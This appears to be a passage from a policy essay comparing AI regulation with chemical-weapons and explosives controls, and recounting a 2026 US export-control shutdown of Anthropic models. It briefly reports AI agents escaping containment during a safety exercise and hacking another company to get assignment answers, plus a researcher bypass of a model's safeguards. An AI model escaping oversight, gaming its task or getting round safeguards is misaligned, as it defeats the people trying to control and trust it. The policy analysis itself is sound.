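Poisonings are a different kind of failure. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. He survived, but a local woman died after her partner found the fake perfume bottle that held the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

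Routine inspections could hardly have prevented this, because inspectors look for production in tonnes and an assassination takes only grams. The treaty works much better against arsenals than against small-scale uses like this one. A government may also lawfully keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, which gives it a plausible explanation for having the poison and the chemists in the same building.

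### Buying the ingredients of a bomb

Explosives can be made from chemicals sold in hardware shops, so governments have to deal with thousands of sellers instead of a few dozen plants. The European Union's current rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021.

Hydrogen peroxide is a bleach and disinfectant that bomb-makers also want. A shop can sell strong solutions to a member of the public only if the country runs a licensing scheme and the customer has a licence. If a customer says she runs a cleaning business, the shop must ask for proof of identity, her trade and what she wants the chemical for, and keep the record for 18 months. It must report a suspicious deal within 24 hours, whether or not the sale went ahead. Weaker solutions remain on general sale. California has similar record-keeping rules for lock picks, but they don't require the seller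 to judge the customer.

These rules replaced a weaker set from 2013. Official reviews of the 2013 rules found that fewer of the restricted chemicals were on sale, partly because some shops had chosen to stop stocking them, and that police were receiving more reports. They also found that national schemes differed and that many sellers didn't know which of their products the rules covered.

Those are measures of activity, and attacks are harder to interpret. The European Commission lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all after the first rules began to apply. So those rules didn't stop determined people. They may have stopped others, or forced them to make weaker bombs or buy where a shopkeeper would notice, but attacks are so rare that a few more or fewer in a year prove little. The regulation set a deadline of 2 February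 2026 for a full evaluation, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*, and any evaluation will face the same difficulty.

### What made control possible

An army that wants to fight with sarin needs tonnes of ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment, storage and trained staff, all of which inspectors can find. Because inspectors need something to find, some advocates of controlling AI on the nuclear model look for something physical to count. Controls on chemical weapons have been weakest where the amounts are tiny, as in the Salisbury poisoning, or where the material is widely available, as with chlorine.

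The number of producers matters too. About ten organisations account for Britain's Schedule 1 and 2 declarations. The encryption controls began with similarly few suppliers, but broke down once volunteers in many countries began writing encryption programs.

The chemical industry also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) during the 1997 ratification debate, reports that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had backed the treaty for more than a decade. The association's 193 companies had over 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals. Its president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about trade secrets. In FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, he said the industry then helped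 write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly.

Companies had selfish reasons for this. They may have wanted to repair a reputation damaged by Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. They would also have lost customers if their countries had stayed outside the treaty, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Under the encryption controls, by contrast, companies lost trade by obeying the rules. And no large company's business depended on selling nerve gas, whereas officials wanted to restrict the main products of companies that made encryption software and security tools.

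I think the purpose-based definition helped win that support, because a company making plastics from phosgene never had to accept that its product was a weapon. Without declarations and inspections, the definition would be much less useful, because purpose is hard to see from outside and officials would usually discover it only after an attack.

### Treaty or taboo?

Critics doubted from the start that the treaty would do much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the treaty would be hard to verify and enforce, and that inspections would burden American businesses, perhaps even farms that used certain fertilisers. Syria's case supports the first complaint. The second looks exaggerated judging by Britain, which had between five and ten inspections a year from 2023 to 2025.

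One objection is that countries gave up chemical weapons for reasons other than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gas drifts with the wind, soldiers can wear masks, and ordinary explosives usually kill more reliably. People have also long regarded poison as a shameful way to fight. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep them, and the main armies in Europe didn't use their large stocks of gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, probably partly because they feared retaliation. In 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect, Congress ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile, though it expected newer chemical weapons to replace it.

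A ban is easier to agree on when generals don't much want the weapon, and restraint in using chemical weapons began decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty didn't cause it. But Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, so neither shame nor doubts about its military value were enough to stop a government that thought it would help. The United States and the Soviet Union also each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons while the taboo was in place. In 1990, while the treaty was still under negotiation, they agreed to destroy most of these stockpiles, so the treaty was only partly responsible for their destruction. The treaty did add a system in which foreign inspectors watched the weapons being destroyed and then kept visiting the factories, which the taboo had never produced.

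## What policies follow from calling AI a weapon or a general tool?

Chemical weapons inspectors can visit factories. People who want similar controls on AI usually hope that inspectors can track computer chips instead, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies make. People who see AI as a general tool doubt that guarding chips or models will keep a capability from criminals for long, and would rather protect the criminals' potential targets.

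A hospital's security team might want an AI model that finds software flaws, because the hospital's scanners and booking system run old programs that nobody has checked for years. A criminal might want the same model to break in, lock the patients' records and demand a ransom. Both would type nearly the same request. A policy has to settle who gets the model, who checks, and who is responsible for the damage if the criminal succeeds.

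### Chips as uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for the weapon side. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers, at the time. They grant that AI resembles electricity in its range of uses, but they think this comparison hides the danger and prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They describe superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) as a way to speed up all future military invention, not quite as a weapon itself.

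*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might build things its rivals couldn't counter, such as a missile shield that made their nuclear arsenals useless. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it wouldn't, but they could sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missiles aimed at data centres. If every state expects this, it argues, none will dare to race for sole control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states agree on steps of escalation beforehand, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of them to prevent panic.

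Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, objected that this threat may not deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it stopped or was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. They add that rivals can aim their threats at especially dangerous steps, such as letting AI systems do all the research on their successors, which leaves the state a safer way to continue. This is a decent reply, but it defends something weaker than the original idea, since states could still race, only more slowly and at greater expense.

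The other weak point is timing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could open a large gap quickly. David Abecassis asks how rivals could react if the gap opened in only days or weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. So the theory works only if the leap is big enough to frighten other governments and slow enough for them to interrupt. That could happen, but estimates of the leap's speed are guesses because nobody has seen one yet.

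Deterrence between superpowers does not protect the hospital from criminals and terrorists. To counter them, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from such people. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and companies would guard model weights like state secrets. Companies would also screen their customers, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens. The hospital could get the flaw-finding model after an identity check, while the criminal would get a version that refuses to look for flaws.

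They prefer government testing and a presumption that the developer is liable for misuse, which gives companies a financial reason to screen well. They don't ask for a licence before each release, and they reject leaving the industry alone, a worldwide pause, and a crash programme to win an American monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against simply giving everyone the model because hospitals and power companies fix flaws slowly, sometimes years after a repair exists. If a criminal and a hospital get the same list of flaws on Monday, the criminal can start work that evening, while the hospital has to find staff, money and a weekend when it can switch off the scanners. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation only buys time.

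Some proposals borrow more directly from nuclear history. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews, is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny key inputs such as chips to countries that stay out. Hospitals in those countries might miss out on the benefits. Hatz also recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead. China could easily object to a group built around American chips for the same reason.

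Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, is more sceptical about treaties. She finds that states have made binding agreements about technologies that do physical damage, such as nuclear fission and poison gas, but not about information technologies, in which she includes advanced AI. This division is a bit too neat. She lists the radio spectrum as an information technology, yet states share it out under a treaty, and autonomous weapons, which do physical damage, are covered only by a political declaration. She is right, though, that decades of talks about cyberattacks have produced no treaty to stop them.

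The weapon frame doesn't always lead to restrictions. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because in a military race "speed wins". Senator Ted Cruz has used the race with China as a reason to spare AI developers from rules.

### Defending the target

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the model is the wrong place to stop misuse. A criminal who wants a hospital clerk's password might ask a model to summarise her public posts, and then to write her a friendly email about parking permits. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model has no information about how he will combine the answers. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would also refuse similar ones from the hospital's own publicity office. Email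 filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, including chip export controls, licences to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. The know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce these restrictions. Limiting AI to a few companies also means that many services would share the same models and the same flaws, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. And only those companies' researchers could study the models closely enough to make them safer.

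Instead of nonproliferation, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and keep functioning. Their proposals include legal protection for security researchers, early-warning systems, incident reporting, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They also cautiously support open models and more competition, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one. Compromise won't remove this conflict, because central control may help against a runaway system but do harm if the main danger is people abusing AI.

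In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI develops abilities its makers don't foresee, so governments may need to keep some products off the market. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it acts before any harm occurs, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic seems to do all three.

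They also point out that for years software tools have found flaws faster than people can, that anyone could download these tools, and that defenders came to rely on them. This is a good precedent but not a completely comforting one, since they admit that the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They admit that AI now puts hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. They call Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model for finding flaws, important but insufficient, and they allow that limiting access might help for a short time.

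The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If it is right, defenders won't have years to adjust, as they did with earlier tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view has a problem even if the jump never comes. They expect AI to change the economy gradually because organisations take a long time to buy new products and rearrange their work. They note that an attacker can skip these steps. The hospital can't, so the slowness that protects its clerks' jobs also delays its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should fund and organise help for places like hospitals, but they say frankly that the American government has been bad at this. They suspect that is one reason why orders against AI companies look tempting, and they are probably right, but the hospital would still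 lack help.

### Is there an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who once worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, wrote that "AI is not a weapon" and compared it to general technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. To judge whether countries were in an arms race over its military uses, he used a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who looked for military spending that grows more than 10% a year after inflation, when 4 to 5% is normal. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre put the share at about 1% and still saw no arms race, though he did see an intense competition over technology.

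He worries that believing in a race could make armies careless. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. His argument supports testing AI thoroughly before armies use it, whatever rivals do.

Budget shares may greatly understate military competition in AI. Private companies pay for most AI development, and Scharre leaves out their spending because most of it isn't for weapons. But an army can use a commercial model that finds software flaws without having paid to develop it. Scharre's advice about testing applies whether AI is called a weapon or a general tool, since companies rush products out too.

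### Duties for the most powerful models

The European Union and California let companies sell powerful models but require them to look for dangers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

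California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so the ransom attack on our hospital would almost certainly not qualify.

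Wang and colleagues think rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. A model that writes children's stories, screens job applicants and checks code raises different problems in each use. These uses share little beyond technical facts such as model size and computing power, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and every link in the chain that leads to harm. For the hospital, that chain might include the scanner's maker and the service through which criminals collect ransoms.

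This criticism fits hiring software better than models that find security flaws. Regulators can check the employers who use hiring software, but they can't check every criminal who might use a model to find flaws, and the developer is one of the few people they can find. The European and Californian thresholds also only decide which developers' models need attention. The testing that Europe requires can then show what a model can do.

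### Defining a weaponized model

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object to using computing power even as a starting point. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware, and Chinese firms have trained leading models on chips that complied with American export rules. They also blame the missing definition of harm for unstable policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and model weights. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. It did not have to show that the danger had passed, because no one had defined the danger precisely.

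One proposal would call an AI system weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a lopsided advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. A system that makes such harm materially easier would also count. A system that would first need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone might adapt to spot tanks, would not. To apply the definition, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would run constantly updated tests on secure government-backed computers, such as measuring whether a model can write working exploits and how long it takes. The Commerce Department would adjust its export thresholds based on the results.

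This is the most careful attempt to define "weapon" for AI, but its capability criterion groups the hospital with the criminal, even though its intent criterion separates them. Gupta and Reddie give the autonomous discovery of software flaws as an example of making harm easier. Capability alone is enough under their definition, so the model that Firefox's defenders used would count as weaponized even if no criminal ever used it. A regulator could fix this by also testing how much a model helps defenders, and limiting how far its help to attackers exceeds its help to defenders. Gupta and Reddie warn, however, that companies can tune models to pass tests and that a central tester can become a bottleneck.

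They also overstate the mirage for hacking. The model behind the Firefox fixes was among the most powerful in the world, so training scale seems to matter for finding flaws, at least for the first few months before others catch up. Their military examples support their view better.

Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, reject sorting AI into harmless and weaponized systems. They accept that AI can help medicine and education, but argue that its open-ended uses extend easily to war, and that its autonomy lets people break killing into automated steps of identifying, tracking and attacking. The first point is also true of steel and computers, so it can't show that AI is especially violent. The second is more specific and could support a rule that a person must approve each attack. But it wouldn't help anyone distinguish a hospital's use of AI from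 a criminal's, since both use the same supposedly violent technology.

### A ban on listed traits

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go much further. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. In their announcement, they cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported.

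*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, adds that the ban would cover dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command. Individuals who violate the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, about the same as for illegally developing a nuclear weapon.

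The bill is therefore a weapon-style ban, but it defines what is banned differently from the chemical weapons treaty. That treaty lets a factory keep phosgene for making plastics. The bill has no such exception because its sponsors fear the system itself as well as its users, and a system that people can't control is dangerous even when its purpose is good.

The first half of the definition is difficult because a model that writes code, passes law exams and translates Portuguese already matches most people across a broad range of tasks. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Supporters could answer that the pause is meant to cover today's most advanced work, and that a ban which waits for obvious superintelligence would come too late. But then it might be illegal for the hospital to use the flaw-finding model, depending on how an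 agency that doesn't exist yet interprets one sentence. The trait about shutdown commands is narrower and easier to test. Casar has since called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, and that ban would also be narrower.

### Who gets the model

| Position | Hospital's team | Criminal | Who checks | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
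| Hendrycks and colleagues | Gets the full model after vetting | Gets a version that refuses | The developer checks customers; the government tests models | The criminal, and presumably the developer |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gets the model, ideally with public help | Probably gets it too | Security testers check the hospital's systems | Mainly the criminal |
| EU rules | Depends on the developer's safeguards | Depends on the same safeguards | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The criminal; the developer if it neglected its duties |
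| SB 53 | Up to the developer | Up to the developer | The developer, which reports to the state | The criminal; the developer if it broke its published plan |
| Gupta and Reddie | Unclear, since the model counts as weaponized | Should not get it | Federal testers | The criminal; they leave the developer's share open |
| Superintelligence ban | Gets nothing if the model meets the definition | Gets nothing lawfully | A new federal agency | The developer |

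In the table, only vetting clearly gives the model to the hospital and withholds it from the criminal. The size of that advantage depends on how long the criminal has to wait. Suppose vetted defenders get a new model 90 days before an equally good one becomes available to anyone. In the first week, the model finds a flaw in the hospital's booking system. The supplier takes 30 days to write a fix and the hospital takes another 40 to install it, so the hospital finishes about two weeks before the criminal can get the second model. If the second model arrives after 60 days instead, the criminal has more than two weeks to break in.

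Now suppose the model also finds a flaw in a scanner whose maker has gone bankrupt, so no fix is coming. The hospital can take the scanner off the network or save up for a new one, and a 90-day head start barely matters. Only the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help, and those measures cost money.

### Facts, words and values

Much of the disagreement over the word "weapon" is about what it applies to. Scharre means AI as a whole when he says it isn't a weapon, while Gupta and Reddie mean particular systems with particular capabilities, so both can be right. People who use opposite words also agree on a surprising amount of policy. Hendrycks and colleagues present DNA screening as a model for AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of DNA orders. Neither side's essays rely on licences for AI developers, and both sides treat limits on access as a way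 to gain time.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how much AI helps an attacker, partly because they compare it with different things. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an expert who already has good automated tools, so they see AI as adding a modest amount. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about people who could not have mounted the attack without AI, who may gain enormously from it. Researchers could measure both gains by having experts and novices attack the same practice network, with and without an AI model.

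The other factual dispute is about how fast defences adapt, and each side may be right about different industries. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, while a hospital may run the same scanner for fifteen years. If data from each industry confirmed this difference, it would make sense to release a flaw-finding model to software companies first and delay wider release for as long as the slower industries were using the time to improve their defences.

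People could agree on every figure about patches and break-ins and still disagree about whether to let the hospital have the model. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count predictions of AI catastrophe among those beliefs. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe has even a small chance of killing everyone will find that principle far too risky.

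## What happened when the United States put AI models under export control?

The United States first tried to control exports of AI models in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the dual-use list. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers kept the weights private, and did not restrict weights that anyone could already download.

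A control list entry for model weights looks much like older export controls, because a foreign army with a copy could use the model for years without the developer's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule covered weights but left open whether the model itself counts as controlled technology. A designer in Toronto who used a model through a website, without receiving its weights, could have kept using it.

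The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule because it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review. For the next thirteen months the dual-use list had no entry for model weights.

### From a voluntary test to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Officials and developers would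 choose the trusted partners together.

Trump's order drew on both frames. He told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is a use-based rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, compares the order's approach to powerful models with the way the Wassenaar lists treat lasers and sensors. But Trump wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

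A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive work. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

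At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

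On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under control for everyone. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is odd for a safety measure but normal for an arms licence, since Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers and Fable 5 was for the general public.

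On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

### Two accounts of the danger

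Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards so that it would look for software flaws. No one disputes this, but officials and the company disagree about how much it mattered.

In his first letter, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Sacks, who used the term "cyber weapon", said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or take the model down. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Another told Politico that officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

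*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. The company tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Even its small Haiku 4.5 could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic described the bypass as minor, said it allowed only routine defensive work, and wrote that nobody had found a technique that broadly unlocked Fable's dangerous abilities.

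Within two days of the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. They were judging from public information, and some were presumably customers who wanted the model back. Their view still deserves some weight, because they would be among the first to suffer if the model had become a weapon for attackers.

The government has published no test results that could be used to check any of this. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risk. Pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they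 were "extraordinarily strong". If Kessler and Anthropic are both describing the same tests fairly, CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong and Commerce shut the model down anyway. However, only Anthropic has reported CAISI's verdict, and it has an obvious interest in doing so.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for the missing facts. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) contains twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard. The question about other models' capability is close to the foreign-availability question in ordinary export law. Anthropic later made it the first of four measures for scoring a bypass: how far it takes an attacker beyond widely available tools, how many kinds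 of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On the company's evidence, this bypass scores low on the first two.

Some people suspected that Commerce was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding the company's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

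Neither court was considering the export order. The best evidence against a grudge is that two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them, to hold back a model. However, only Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution, even though OpenAI's existing model could apparently find the same flaws, and that is the best evidence for a grudge. Different offices may have had different motives.

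### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private written notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Officials can issue them without public comment or approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Kessler told the committee that nobody had conducted an interagency review of Lutnick's letter.

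Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the provision is an odd choice for an order that also covered Anthropic employees from countries such as Canada and Norway. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

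The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. It could more easily justify a worldwide control, but the House members pointed out that it also requires an interagency process and public notice. Lutnick seems to have relied on the regulation to act quickly and on the statute to act broadly. It is doubtful that he could do both without following the process the statute requires.

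Then there is the question of what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein separates the weights, the dangerous answers a model might give, and any use of the running model at all. Export law fits these very unevenly:

| What Commerce might control | Whose access would need a licence | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good |
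| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive such an answer | Arguable |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Poor |

Giving an employee a model's weights is plausibly a deemed export, because she receives the technology itself, but a user who types a question never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to put remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the Commerce Department lacked the power to do so.

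Commerce could reply that using a model is a slow way of acquiring it. Rivals can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make a model one. The comparison is good but not perfect, since distillation may be cheaper and work better than reconstructing source code.

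Rozenshtein suggests that Fable's answers might be controlled technology, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. The 2021 rule on exploits gives this idea some support. If someone in a Russian ministry got Fable to write the core of a spyware program, the reply would look a lot like the "technology" that rule covers. A wedding speech written for a German user plainly would not, and a report sent to a software maker so that it could fix a flaw would be exempt.

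This theory avoids the question of whether the user receives anything, but it would have justified only a much smaller order. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no dangerous answers or controlled items. He could have defended the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument would then depend on whether the company's filters worked, which officials and Anthropic already disputed.

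Commerce also began by relaxing the restriction with the strongest legal basis. Controls on foreign employees' access to weights fit the deemed-export rule best, but they kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the repair. The second letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5, while every foreign customer of Fable 5 remained blocked, even though their use probably wasn't an export.

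Officials had other laws to choose from, but none fit much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials," which may well include a model's answers. Commerce could have added the models to the dual-use list, but it had removed the closest entry when it withdrew the 2025 rule.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It told the court that the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. Legion also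 argued that the models and their answers were protected informational materials.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers complained that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption cases also ended after officials changed the rules, but those plaintiffs had won some rulings by then. No judge has ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce can claim again that it is.

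### Voluntary, with a threat behind it

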